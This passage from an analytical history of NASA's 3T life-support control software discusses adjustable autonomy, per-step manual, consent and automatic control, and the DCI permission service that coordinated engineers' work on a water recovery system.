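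That is possible if most failures happened during the day and the saved state made restarts quick. But it would be a short time in which to diagnose and replace a failed part, and a single overnight power failure could have lasted nearly six hours. Besides planned maintenance, the team may have left out other stoppages, such as time in a protected state when the skill managers were still running.

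The count also probably began in mid-March 2001, shortly before the engineers added the watchdog. It may therefore exclude one or both of the failures that let air into the beds and membranes. Bonasso and colleagues attribute the high figure to the modular design and to the ease of changing code written in Lisp, the language of the upper tiers. Both probably helped, but the watchdog may have helped too.

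Even an exact uptime figure would not show how often people intervened. A power failure at 11 p.m. could reduce uptime by six hours but require only a short restart in the morning. The duty engineer made about 1,100 routine checks in 282 days, and these did not lower the uptime percentage.

Uptime also does not measure whether the system produced drinking water, which was the water team's goal. The software could run perfectly while post-processing rejected the water and sent it back to the feed tank.

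In their 2004 paper, Schreckenghost and colleagues describe supporting the control software as a "part-time" job that engineers fitted around their other work. "Part-time" describes the water test better than "unattended", although they do not report how many hours the job took.

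## Switching individual tasks between manual and automatic control

Engineers who looked after 3T alongside their other work rarely needed to take over the whole system. An engineer purging a microbe tube, for example, wanted to control that tube's airflow and one pressure shutdown while 3T handled everything else. Dorais and colleagues noted in 1998 that many automated systems did not allow this, because users had to run them either entirely automatically or entirely manually.

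If automatic control can only be switched on or off as a whole, people who want to do one task by hand must take over others as well. If staff had turned 3T off to purge a tube, they would also have had to adjust the feed pump to hold the separator tank at mid-level, start the evaporator whenever its brine reservoir filled and send substandard water back for another pass. The team had to do this kind of work in the spring of 2000, when the failing power supply led it to run two subsystems by hand.

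Schreckenghost and colleagues warn in their 2004 paper that a single switch also makes it harder to return to autonomy. They do not explain why, but the restarts in the water laboratory suggest a reason. The software has no record of what happened while it was off, such as which valves people moved or how far a processing cycle got. A saved state helps after a short halt, but it becomes less accurate the longer people run the equipment themselves.

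### Four meanings of "level"

Adjustable autonomy lets a system move among many levels of autonomy while it operates. Dorais and colleagues give "level" four meanings and illustrate each with an uncrewed Mars rover. All four have equivalents in the Johnson tests.

| What the level measures | Rover example | Equivalent in the 3T tests |
|---|---|---|
| How complex a command the system can carry out | Driving straight for 10 meters, or finding layers in a rock | Turning one valve, or saving up oxygen for a burn |
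| How many subsystems it controls | Its motion only, or its motion and its science equipment | Three water subsystems while one is under repair, or all four |
| When it overrides a person | Rejecting a command that would cause harm | Shutting down a tube that staff are purging |
| How long it runs by itself | A day or a year | A few hours for 3T's early robots, or months for life support |

These levels can change separately. When engineers added the purge flag, 3T still controlled the same four subsystems for the same number of hours, but it overrode the staff less often.

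Dorais and colleagues wanted people to be able to intervene as much as they liked while needing to do so as little as possible. They also argued that much of the work of building a fully autonomous system goes into handling situations that will probably never arise, so it is simpler to build one that can call on a person for help.

### Classifying the reasons for intervention

The developers classified the reasons for human involvement several times, and their lists differ. Schreckenghost's 1999 list of four situations came from the gas test alone. The 2002 article covered both tests and separated infrequent anomalies from jobs that were hard to automate, such as calibrating sensors.

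The 2004 paper lists reasons people might reconfigure equipment or software during an extended mission. It gives only a few examples, but events from both tests fit its categories fairly well.

| Reason to reconfigure | Gas test | Water test |
|---|---|---|
| A new phase of operation | Preparing the airlock for a waste burn | Changing from a 24-hour to an 18-hour day |
| A new objective | Trying a different way of moving gas | Cutting the ion exchange beds to a third of their size |
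| An anomaly | Planting extra wheat after crop losses | Purging clogged tubes |
| Something learned during the test | Removing iodine from the crew's drinking water | Cleaning the membranes every four cycles |
| Equipment that is faulty or costly to repair | Rewriting a procedure to suit a reversed flow controller | Running pumps at fixed settings during the computer resets |
| Changes to the control software | Revising control strategies | Adding watchdog timers |

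Some events fit more than one row of the table. The slough interval changed both because of something the team learned and because the membranes were wearing. Calibration has no obvious row because the 2004 paper discusses maintenance separately.

The reasons also call for different kinds of control. A purge needed a suspension of about twenty minutes, after which normal operation resumed. The new slough interval needed a lasting change to one number, which engineers could make without taking over the membranes. A system that offers only fully manual or fully automatic control suits neither case.

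### Taking over one task

3T's developers had already worked out how to switch single tasks between manual and automatic control while building a control system for the space shuttle's robot arm. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) describes how they gave each basic task both an automatic and a manual method where possible, then selected one by setting the level of autonomy. This fitted easily into 3T because the sequencer already chose among methods according to current conditions, as it did when saving oxygen for a burn, and could treat the level of autonomy as another condition.

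For a valve, the automatic method might activate the skill that turns it and wait for a sensor to confirm the new position. The manual method might prompt a person to turn the valve and wait for the person's confirmation. Either way, the larger procedure could then continue unchanged.

In the gas test, engineers could change the level for a single procedure or a whole subsystem while the software was running. The 1999 design also had safety interlocks that suspended all control.

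Monitoring ran separately from control, so switching to manual stopped 3T's commands but not its warnings. Dorais and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a Mars crew member replacing the wick in an evaporator. If the crew member forgot to turn the evaporator off first, the software would detect this and raise an alert, even though the replacement was entirely manual.

Continued monitoring also made it easier to return to automatic control. While an engineer operated the pumps, the software kept recording the resulting pressures and tank levels, so its information about the system was reasonably up to date when it resumed control. It could still miss a change to a hand-operated valve that had no sensor.

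Engineers could make smaller adjustments without suspending anything. They could take a single sensor offline, change a setpoint, or specify which instrument they preferred the software to use.

### Commanding a device, a procedure or a subsystem

People also needed to be able to give commands at different levels of detail. The start of a brine purge in the reverse osmosis unit is a good example, because Bonasso and colleagues published part of the code. The procedure had five steps:

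1. Start the main feed pump at its normal speed.
2. Stop the recirculation pump.
3. Turn the outlet valve to "reject", which relieves the pressure downstream.
4. Turn the process valve to "purge".
5. Turn the outlet valve to "tank".

At the device level, an engineer would give each command separately. The engineer could stop after the second step to inspect something, but would have to remember the order of the steps. Skipping the third step, for example, would mean starting the purge without relieving the downstream pressure.

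At the procedure level, the engineer gives one command and the sequencer carries out all five steps, checking the pumps and valves as it goes. At the subsystem level, the engineer might mark reverse osmosis as unavailable or put it in standby, and let the software choose the procedures.

The 2002 article predicted that people would need low-level commands, such as turning on a pump, less often than other kinds. But the developers still had good reason to provide them. They had tested each subsystem's hardware using a display that switched individual skills on and off, and the same kind of access could help an engineer find out whether a fault was in a pump or in the procedure that ran it.

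People could also change the contents of the sequencer's memory, which the 1999 paper describes as volunteering new information to the control system. The purge flag worked this way. Such a change can be the least disruptive kind of intervention, because the person supplies a fact and the software adjusts its behavior.

### When the software needs a person

Control can also pass in the other direction. In the demonstration by Malin and Schreckenghost, a simulated air system removed carbon dioxide, converted it into water and methane, and split the water to produce oxygen. A diagnosis program called Livingstone, from NASA's Ames Research Center, compared the temperature readings with the values predicted if each device were working.

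If the heat exchanger turned off unexpectedly, the recovery would go as follows:

1. The readings show no drop in temperature across the heat exchanger.
2. Livingstone identifies the heat exchanger as off and notifies the sequencer.
3. The sequencer selects a recovery procedure, which prompts a person to turn the heat exchanger back on.
4. The temperature falls, Livingstone reports that the fault has gone, and normal control resumes.

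The sequencer could restart a failed air blower by itself, and the heat exchanger was probably no harder to diagnose. But according to the slides, people had to tell the software what state the heat exchanger was in, which suggests that the software had no direct connection to it.

The person therefore supplied one missing action in an otherwise automatic recovery. This is a much smaller interruption than switching the whole air system to manual control, and nobody has to watch the temperatures. But the recovery has to wait for the person to respond, and a demonstration on a simulator could not show how long that would take during ordinary work.

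### Setting the level for each step of a procedure

Several of 3T's developers later applied the same idea to the written procedures that astronauts and flight controllers follow. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost (2007) wrote in *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* that ground controllers ran the space station's life support mainly by working through such procedures and sending commands, with some onboard software for protection. They said this arrangement would become unwieldy on missions with longer communication delays.

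In *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2006), the same engineers proposed procedures that either a person or a computer could carry out. *Developing and Executing Goal-Based, Adjustably Autonomous Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) gave more detail. NASA had tens of thousands of procedures for the shuttle and station, some tens of pages long. People carried them out by reading each instruction, finding the right display, sending the command and checking the result.

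One procedure configured a power module after someone had turned it on. The module works much like a household circuit breaker box. In the first step, the operator pressed a button labeled "Common Clear", then checked that one display field was blank and another read "OK". To automate this, the engineers had to link each instruction to an exact command or reading and specify the value that counted as success.

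They also had to write down information that procedures usually leave out. The hardware may require an operator to close an isolation valve before opening a flow valve, but other steps are ordered only to make them easier to remember. Crews learn the difference in training, whereas software needs explicit conditions for when a step may start, what must remain true during it and when it has finished. The 2008 team found that the two station procedures it encoded often did not state these conditions.

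#### Three levels of control

The team interviewed flight controllers and settled on three levels.

| Level | Who acts | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person, using the usual displays | Marks the current step, prompts the person and waits for confirmation |
| Consent | The software, once a person approves | Asks for permission, then proceeds as in automatic mode; if the person refuses, it stops the procedure |
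| Automatic | The software | Checks the conditions, sends the command and looks for its effect in the readings |

An operator can set the level of automation for a whole procedure, a step or a single instruction, and the most specific setting applies. Suppose an operator sets a procedure to automatic, step 10 to consent, and one instruction in that step to manual. The software runs the first nine steps, prompts the operator for permission to run the other instructions in step 10, and leaves the manual one to the operator.

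The person who writes the procedure limits switching by marking each action as manual only, automatic only or mixed. An action may have to stay manual because the system has no suitable sensor or cannot send the command. Flight rules may require human approval for some actions, and others may depend on human judgment. Actions that need a response within milliseconds belong in the spacecraft's flight software because the procedure software is too slow.

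Under this scheme, replacing a wick in the water system would have been a manual-only task. An extra slough of the membranes could have been a mixed task, since the software could perform it but a person might want to approve it first.

These limits help explain why operators might accept partial automation, which lets them automate the steps they are comfortable with and leave the rest as they were. A mixed action already includes both methods, so changing its level of automation does not alter the procedure, and NASA would not have to certify it again. The 2008 paper presents this as a major advantage.

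Certifying both methods does not test every mixture of them. A procedure with eight steps that can each run at three levels of automation has 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Most are probably harmless, but a person might finish a manual step in a way that whoever wrote the next automatic step did not expect. The software checks the written conditions before it acts, which offers some protection.

#### Trials on simulators and a robot

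The team tried the approach on a detailed simulation of the space station's power system. They made a power switch trip unexpectedly, which cut power to everything downstream, then used a procedure to diagnose the fault and close the switch again if that was safe. They ran the procedure once with all sixteen steps manual and once with eight of them automatic, and it succeeded both times.

The partly automatic run seemed faster, mostly because nobody had to find the right display before checking a reading. The team calls this evidence "anecdotal" and gives no times. The result shows that the same procedure could work at two settings, but it only weakly supports the 2007 paper by Kortenkamp and colleagues in its claim that the approach reduces errors.

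A second trial used Centaur, a humanoid robot on a mobile base. Operators supervised it with a delay of five to ten seconds. The software had to combine human and robot actions. For example, it waited for a person to confirm that the robot's base was available, then sent the commands to move the base. By the time of publication, the team had written sixteen procedures for the robot and evaluated five.

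In both trials, people made these choices before a procedure began. The gas test software was more flexible because engineers could change its level partway through a task.

Engineers also brought the idea back to life support. *Adjustable Automation for Lunar Habitat Control* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulated habitat that included life support, crew activity, spacewalks and power distribution. They used it to explore adjustable procedures for both routine operation and malfunctions.

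Newer proposals still set limits in advance. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025), for example, proposes pre-approved types of action. This gives coarser control than a setting for each step, and it applies to a trained agent instead of a written procedure.

### Who decides when to hand over

Dorais and colleagues' definition allows software to change its own level of autonomy. With the 2008 procedure tools, only people make that decision. Schreckenghost and colleagues contrast these tools with several systems that do not leave it solely to people. Fong and colleagues let either a person or a robot start a change when the robot ran into trouble. Scerri and colleagues used Markov decision processes, a mathematical method for choosing actions under uncertainty, to decide which person or program should perform a task.

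A simplified rule, which does not come from any of these systems, shows what software needs to make such a decision. Let *e*ₛ be the chance that the software chooses the wrong action, *e*ₚ the chance that a person does, and *L* the loss from a wrong action. If waiting costs *w* an hour and a person will take *t* hours to respond, handing over is worthwhile when

(*e*ₛ − *e*ₚ)*L* > *wt*

Suppose the software would be wrong 10 percent of the time and a person 2 percent. If a mistake does 100 units of harm, referring the decision to a person prevents 8 units on average. If each hour of waiting does 5 units of harm, the software should refer the decision when an answer is expected within about an hour and a half. It should do so during the working day if someone will respond in fifteen minutes, but act by itself at midnight if nobody will respond until six.

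A fixed setting cannot adapt in this way, so a consent step that works well during the day could delay an urgent repair at night. The 2008 paper describes no time limit for an unanswered request.

But the numbers in the rule are hard to obtain. In the water laboratory, the harm from waiting could rise suddenly, because a stopped feed pump did the microbes little damage for several hours and then killed the colony. The chance that the software is wrong is even harder to estimate, because the worst errors are likely to come from situations its designers did not foresee. Software that misjudges such a situation may also be wrong about whether to ask for help.

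The heat exchanger procedure's designers decided in advance which fault needed a person, so the software only had to detect that fault. This is less flexible than calculating each handover, but people can inspect the rule beforehand and know what to expect.

### Losing awareness and skill

Adjustable autonomy assumes that people will be ready to take over. But the developers' 2002 article warns that people who are less involved in daily operations may lose track of what the system is doing, and may become less able to respond to anomalies through lack of practice.

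The developers' first remedy was to notify people of important events. In the ground tests, 3T issued notices when it reconfigured the system, detected an anomaly or responded to one. But an engineer working elsewhere could miss them, which is partly why engineers had to keep interrupting other work to check the system. The developers therefore designed software that would choose whom to notify based on their roles. The 2004 paper adds that notices should become more urgent if a situation worsens, and go to a backup if the first person cannot respond.

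Notices can also distract people, so the developers wanted engineers to be able to catch up later. Their tools recorded which method the software had chosen, what commands it had sent and how the equipment had responded. A sample display in Malin and Schreckenghost's slides lists tasks with their times and whether each succeeded. An engineer who arrived after a fault could use such a history to see what the software had tried.

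A full history takes time to read, so the third remedy was to summarize it. The 2002 article recommends combining planned actions with completed ones and showing each action alongside its intended effect. It also recommends using terms that people recognize, such as "blower valve" instead of "v0102", or the name of an operating mode instead of a long list of valve positions. Later software grouped related events into a single record, such as one for a slough of the biological processor.

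These tools could plausibly help people regain awareness, though the developers do not report testing whether they helped engineers find faults sooner or make fewer mistakes. A summary also depends on what its designer thinks matters. In the water laboratory, the early displays continued to look normal during the hour after a bad network packet halted the sequencer.

Keeping engineers skilled is a harder problem, because reading about a recovery doesn't give them practice in performing one. The water engineers probably stayed in practice because their experimental equipment failed so often. A more reliable system would have given them fewer chances to learn.

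Setting individual steps to manual could provide some of that practice. The 2008 paper suggests doing this in special circumstances when people want to be more involved, and a crew could also do it for training. The software would still prompt them through the procedure and display the procedure's conditions. But a crew following prompts would mostly rehearse known procedures and get less practice diagnosing faults that no procedure covers.

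## Preventing conflicting commands from people and software

Setting a task to manual stops the software from interfering with the person doing it, but it does not stop a colleague from starting other work on the same equipment. Schreckenghost and colleagues report in their 2002 article that, during the water test, control team members commonly phoned or emailed one another about manual work. This worked only if people remembered to do it and knew whom their work would affect.

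A shared schedule can prevent some conflicts. In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues proposed a central plan that would assign people's work in advance. But repairs and extra cleanings often come up at short notice, so the researchers also wanted software that would keep unplanned work from interfering with jobs already under way.

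Martin and colleagues described a first version of this command and authorization service in 2004. It belonged to a larger set of programs called Distributed Collaboration and Interaction (DCI), which 3T's developers built to help people work with automated control software. The service addressed three risks:

- **Undone work.** The software or another person might immediately reverse or destroy what someone had just done.
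- **Blocked work.** One person might interfere with a colleague's job or prevent it altogether, for example by shutting off water that the colleague needed.
- **Unsafe hardware.** A combination of actions might leave equipment in a damaging state, such as a pump trying to draw water from a blocked source.

### One request from start to finish

Martin and colleagues distinguish "authorization", which is permission to act on the system, from "commanding", which also requires the system to be ready for a particular job. The service had to provide both.

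Three kinds of program were meant to prevent conflicting commands. Each user had their own liaison program, called an Ariel agent, which passed on requests and messages. A central permission manager recorded who could act on which part of the system. A third program, closely linked to 3T, predicted what a job would affect and started the preparations for that job.

Suppose an engineer wants to replace the reverse osmosis membranes. The request would go as follows:

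1. The engineer selects the job, and the liaison program sends the request to the permission manager.
2. The companion program goes through the stored preparation procedure to find which parts of the system it affects. In this case it affects all four subsystems, because reverse osmosis has to shut down and its neighbors have to go into standby.
3. The companion program also gets the current states of eight valves and ten pumps from 3T and lists any that differ from what the job requires.
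4. The permission manager checks whether anyone already holds permission for an overlapping part of the system. If so, it refuses the request and shows the engineer the conflicting permissions and the list of differences.
5. Otherwise it grants permission. If the engineer decides to go ahead, 3T prepares the equipment. When a step involves a hand-operated device, the software prompts the engineer and waits for confirmation.
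6. The permission manager tells the engineer that the system is ready, and the engineer replaces the membranes.
7. The engineer reports that the work is finished. The permission manager tells the companion program that the job no longer needs the special state, then releases the permission.

Permission depends only on who else is working, not on the differences found in the third step. The engineer uses the list of differences to see what has to change. Some valves and pumps will nearly always be in the wrong state, because reverse osmosis is usually running when somebody asks to replace its membranes.

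Permission comes before preparation because preparation could itself disrupt someone's work. The permission manager also checks every request against a single record, so if two engineers ask for the same subsystem at almost the same moment, only one can get it.

The developers put most of this work in separate programs because 3T had time-critical tasks of its own. They also expected most control systems to be built first and adapted for people later, which is easier if the added software can run outside the controller.

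### Preparing the equipment for each job

The service supported four jobs, and each needed the system in a different state.

| Job | Who does it | Required state | Part probably locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloughing the biological processor's microbe tubes | A person, by hand | Water flowing through the processor; automatic shutdowns for tube pressure suspended | Biological processor |
| Extra slough of the reverse osmosis membranes | 3T, at a person's request | Reverse osmosis shut down | Reverse osmosis |
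| Replacing the reverse osmosis membranes | A person, by hand | Reverse osmosis shut down; subsystems upstream and downstream in standby | Whole system |
| Calibrating the biological processor's pressure sensors | A person, by hand | Processor disconnected from the downstream subsystems and in standby | Whole system |

Martin and colleagues do not list which part each job locked, so the last column is inferred from their general policy. The service locked one subsystem if a job affected only that subsystem, and the whole system if the job affected several subsystems or the flow of water between them.

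No single safe state would have suited all four jobs. The watchdog timers could use one protected state for each subsystem because they only had to prevent damage when contact was lost, but a person about to work on the equipment may need it running. For example, sloughing the microbe tubes requires flowing water, while calibrating the same processor's pressure sensors requires standby. 3T relied mainly on those sensors to control the processor, so it could not safely keep adjusting the equipment while someone applied test pressures to them.

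For the tube slough, the service suspended the pressure shutdowns for as long as the person held permission. Unlike the earlier purge flag, this suspension could not expire during the work. But Martin and colleagues describe no time limit on permissions, so an engineer who went home without releasing one could have left the shutdowns suspended and the processor locked overnight.

Automatic expiry would be risky for other jobs, because it could restart the equipment while someone was replacing a membrane. It would be safer to remind the engineer after the expected finishing time, and to call a colleague if the engineer did not answer.

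3T also needed a programmed procedure for each job it supported. It already had one for the membrane slough, which it performed routinely, but the developers had to write new ones for the other three jobs because 3T had never needed to prepare for them. An engineer with an unusual repair could not get the same help until someone wrote a procedure for it.

### The permission rule

The service could assign permission for five components: the whole water recovery system and each of its four subsystems. It granted permission for a component only if nobody else held permission for that component, anything containing it or anything inside it.

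In symbols, let Auth(*a*, *x*) mean that *a*, a person or program, has permission to act on component *x*. Let Sub(*x*, *y*) mean that *x* is part of *y*. When *b* requests permission for *x*, the permission manager grants Auth(*b*, *x*) if these conditions hold for every *a* and every *y*:

1. ¬Auth(*a*, *x*)
2. Sub(*x*, *y*) ⇒ ¬Auth(*a*, *y*)
3. Sub(*y*, *x*) ⇒ ¬Auth(*a*, *y*)

The sign ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "implies". Under the second condition, for example, if *x* is part of *y*, then nobody holds *y*.

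In one example, engineer A has control of reverse osmosis for an extra slough. Engineer B then asks for control of the biological processor to slough its tubes, and engineer C asks for control of the whole system to replace the membranes.

| Request | Permissions already held | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B asks for the biological processor | A: reverse osmosis | Granted, because neither subsystem contains the other |
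| C asks for the whole system | A: reverse osmosis; B: biological processor | Refused under condition 3 |
| A finishes, and C asks again | B: biological processor | Refused under condition 3 |
| B finishes, and C asks again | None | Granted |
| A asks for reverse osmosis again | C: whole system | Refused under condition 2 |

C has to wait for both of the other engineers, and Martin and colleagues describe no queue to hold C's place. If someone else took post-processing just before B finished, C would have to keep waiting. This could be a serious problem on a busy system. If people held each of the four subsystems a fifth of the time, independently of one another, the whole system would be free only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴).

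Under the rule as stated in words, only permissions held by other people count against a request, but the conditions in the symbolic version also cover the person making the request.

Suppose A finishes the extra slough, sees no improvement and decides to replace the membranes. If nobody else is working, the rule in words lets A extend the permission to the whole system, but the version in symbols requires A to release reverse osmosis first, which would give someone else a chance to take it. The developers probably intended the version in words, since a person can coordinate their own two jobs.

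### Why the service locked whole subsystems

Two jobs that change the same valve both affect the subsystem that contains it, so the rule prevents them from running at the same time. A job that changes the flow between subsystems locks the whole system, so no other job can start. The service must correctly predict which subsystems each job will affect, but it does not need to predict exactly how two jobs might conflict.

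However, the service blocks some work that would be harmless. Suppose one engineer is calibrating the biological processor's pressure sensors, which probably locks the whole system, and a colleague requests an extra slough of the reverse osmosis membranes. The service would reject the second request, although doing both together looks safe and might reduce downtime. The processor is already disconnected and idle, and reverse osmosis has to be shut down for the slough anyway.

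Martin and colleagues wanted to replace this policy with a more precise one. It would allow two jobs at the same time if their required states did not conflict and their actions did not affect any of the same components or readings, such as a tube pressure.

Both parts of that test are necessary because the developers found that jobs could interfere with each other even when their required states were compatible. For example, two people working on the microbe tubes might both need the water flowing and the pressure shutdowns suspended. But if one raised the airflow while the other was measuring the pressure, the measurement would be wrong.

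The software's models were not detailed enough for the more precise test. They recorded whether valves were open and pumps were on, but not the pressures or temperatures a job needed, or how 3T should behave during it. They also left out the manual work, so for three of the four jobs the service could predict what the preparation would affect but not what the person would do afterward.

This gap also weakened the coarse policy. The service would not have locked a subsystem that the manual work affected but the preparation did not change. Even A and B's work in the example, which appears safe to do at the same time, depends on timing. A membrane slough is too short to matter much to B, but a long shutdown of reverse osmosis would slow and eventually stop the feed to the tubes B was working on.

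For the few jobs and situations they considered, Martin and colleagues found that the coarse locking had "not been a disadvantage". That is believable for a laboratory with a small staff, but on a larger system with many repairs under way, people might start to ignore a service that often refused harmless requests.

### Commands outside the permission record

3T did not request permission from the service before acting. The rule allowed for such requests, since *a* and *b* could be programs as well as people, but in 2004 3T's were still only planned. The permission record therefore showed people's activities but not 3T's.

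Suppose 3T is purging brine from reverse osmosis when an engineer asks for an extra slough. Nobody holds permission for the subsystem, so the service grants the request. The engineer might notice from the list of valve and pump differences that a purge is under way, but the service does not check whether it is a bad time to interrupt. A well-written preparation procedure could finish the purge first. Martin and colleagues wanted 3T to hold explicit permissions during critical operations so that people would not unknowingly disrupt them.

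People could also bypass the service. Some commands sent through the software needed a password, but according to the paper, anyone could "walk up to the system and power down a pump at any time". By policy, an engineer whose request was refused was supposed to wait, but in practice could ask the colleague holding the permission to release it, or do the work by hand knowing what it might conflict with.

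Schreckenghost and colleagues originally intended the service to determine whether a crew member was authorized to give commands at all. The 2004 version instead treated everyone who asked as qualified, because its users would be highly trained and its main purpose was coordination.

A sign-out sheet can still prevent accidents, since most conflicts between colleagues are unintentional, but it has to be worth the trouble of using. The service also set the valves and pumps for the job, which gave engineers a reason to use it even when they did not expect a conflict. This helped least with quick jobs such as closing a single valve, so people were probably most likely to do those without asking.

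### Detecting manual work

When somebody bypassed the service, 3T might have no direct way to detect it. This was also a problem during approved work, because the software had to detect when a person had finished a manual step before starting the next one.

In their 2004 paper on human-agent teams, Schreckenghost and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that software can use. Each kind can mislead the software in a different way.

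| Evidence | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A reading shows that a valve has closed | Many hand-operated devices have no sensor |
| Indirect | The person has gone to the place where the work is due | The person may be there for another reason |
| Acknowledgment | The person confirms that the work is done | The person may forget to answer or confirm the wrong step |

They call acknowledgment "conclusive", but the person giving it can be mistaken. If an engineer closes the wrong valve and confirms that the right one is closed, the software will continue on a false assumption. Checking the confirmation against a later pressure or flow reading would catch some of these mistakes.

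A person's location was a rather weak clue to what they were doing. Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues (2004) explain in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* that DCI inferred people's locations from the computers they had logged in to. If someone logged in at a second computer and then logged out, an early version changed their recorded location back to that of the first. The developers fixed this, but a login could still show only that a person was near a computer, not which valve they were turning.

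The evidence is easier to interpret when the software has a record of what someone planned to do. If an engineer is due to replace a filter and the pressure across it drops after they arrive at the laboratory, the software can reasonably infer that they have replaced it. For unplanned work, it has to infer the purpose from the actions alone, which is much harder. The permission service helps because each request includes what the person is about to do.

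The developers accepted that tracking would never be entirely accurate, so they were building a way for people to correct it. A crew member could change a task from "complete" to "not complete" or the reverse. The planner would adjust the schedule at once if the software had not yet marked the task complete, or at the end of the day if it had.

### Emergency override

Strictly enforcing refusals could be dangerous on equipment that keeps people alive. Suppose someone holds the whole water system for a routine calibration when a reverse osmosis pipe starts leaking. A colleague may need to shut a valve immediately, whatever the permission record shows. More precise models would reduce unnecessary refusals but would not help here, because the urgent job really conflicts with the routine one.

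Two papers from 2004 disagree about whether users could override the service's denials in an emergency. Schreckenghost and colleagues write that the service "permits the user to override the denial in emergencies". Martin and colleagues say that they were still building the override, along with rules for notifying the people it would affect. The second account is probably more accurate, because it describes the service in detail and the other paper cites it as the source for its shorter summary. That summary may describe the intended design as if it were finished.

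People could already bypass the service in an emergency, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem. An override would still have been better than a bypass, because it would have left a record, let the service help prepare the equipment and warned the person whose work was being interrupted. For example, someone replacing a membrane needs to know if a colleague is about to restart a pump.

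That warning would have to arrive quickly. When DCI went into use in the water laboratory, it sent urgent notices by pager. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson found in *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy* that engineers forgot to carry the pagers, turn them on or change their batteries, which delayed some important notices by up to ten hours. An alarm beside the equipment would be a safer way to warn someone working on it.

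Asking the holder to release a permission could also be slow. In March 2004 the team simulated a fault while the engineer on duty and the backup were both in meetings, one of them off-site. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that it took around an hour to resolve. That delay might be acceptable for a calibration, but a leak would need a faster response.

### Restoring the system afterward

Schreckenghost and colleagues write that when a person released permission, the service returned the control software to its former state. This is simple when only one job is under way, but harder when jobs overlap. The permission rule normally prevents overlap, though an override would allow it.

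Suppose engineer C is replacing the reverse osmosis membranes, so the biological processor is in standby. Engineer D overrides the lock to calibrate the processor's pressure sensors, which also requires standby. If C finishes first and the service restores the state from before C's job, the processor will start running while D is still feeding test pressures into its sensors.

The service could avoid this by leaving the processor in standby until D finishes. But the processor was already in standby when D started, so restoring its "former state" after D would keep it in standby even though both jobs were done. A long, unnecessary standby might harm the microbes.

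A better method would be to check which components the remaining jobs need after each release. Those components would stay as they are, and 3T would resume control of the rest. In this example, the processor would stay in standby after C finished and return to normal operation when D finished.

Martin and colleagues had preliminary algorithms for deciding which preparations to undo and which to leave in place for other work. They expected the problem to become harder as the models grew more detailed. Returning a valve to its earlier position is easy, but a water level or temperature may have changed during the work, and 3T may need to restore it gradually.

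### Trials of DCI after 2004

The team used DCI in the water laboratory from January 2004 to January 2005, but the published results do not show how well the permission service worked. Schreckenghost and colleagues' account of the first few months describes notification, shared planning and location tracking. Their account of the full year lists command authorization among DCI's capabilities, but its results concern how the software helped engineers follow events and detect problems.

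The test also offered little chance to try the service as Martin and colleagues had described it, because the test involved only the post-processing subsystem. The four jobs the service supported were all on reverse osmosis or the biological processor.

*Aiding Supervision of Automated Life Support Systems* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) also reports on a ground test of DCI. Its abstract describes engineers supervising a water subsystem remotely and does not mention a trial of permissions. *Command and Authorization Services for Multiple Humans Interacting with a Software Control* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2009) covers overrides as well. It appeared in a collection of research from 2004 to 2006, so its 2009 date is not evidence of several more years of use.

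No published figures show how many conflicts the service prevented, how often it refused harmless work or how often people bypassed it. The case for the service rests on its design and on problems engineers had already encountered in the water test, such as shutdowns that interrupted purges.

During the year of use, engineers coordinated without it. Someone working on the control system could accidentally trigger an alarm for lost communication. The engineer on duty learned to check DCI's display of colleagues' locations first and, if the resident expert on the system was in the laboratory, call to ask whether the alarm was real. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that two of the first three such alarms were false.

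In the other case, the alarm was real and relying on the software caused a delay. Communication failed at 5:30 one morning, and the duty engineer's pager had a dead battery. Colleagues got to the laboratory first and saw the problem but did not call, assuming that DCI had already paged the engineer. The engineer found out only on arriving at nine. The team then gave every control engineer a pager and reminded staff to phone even when the software had sent a page.

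A permission service could encourage the same kind of assumption. An engineer who receives permission might think that nobody else is touching the equipment, when permission means only that nobody else has asked for it. The service would also have to keep its record of permissions through restarts. From June 2004 the team restarted DCI about every eleven days, and each restart usually took less than ten minutes. If a restart erased the record while someone was replacing a membrane, the service could give a second person permission to work on the same subsystem.
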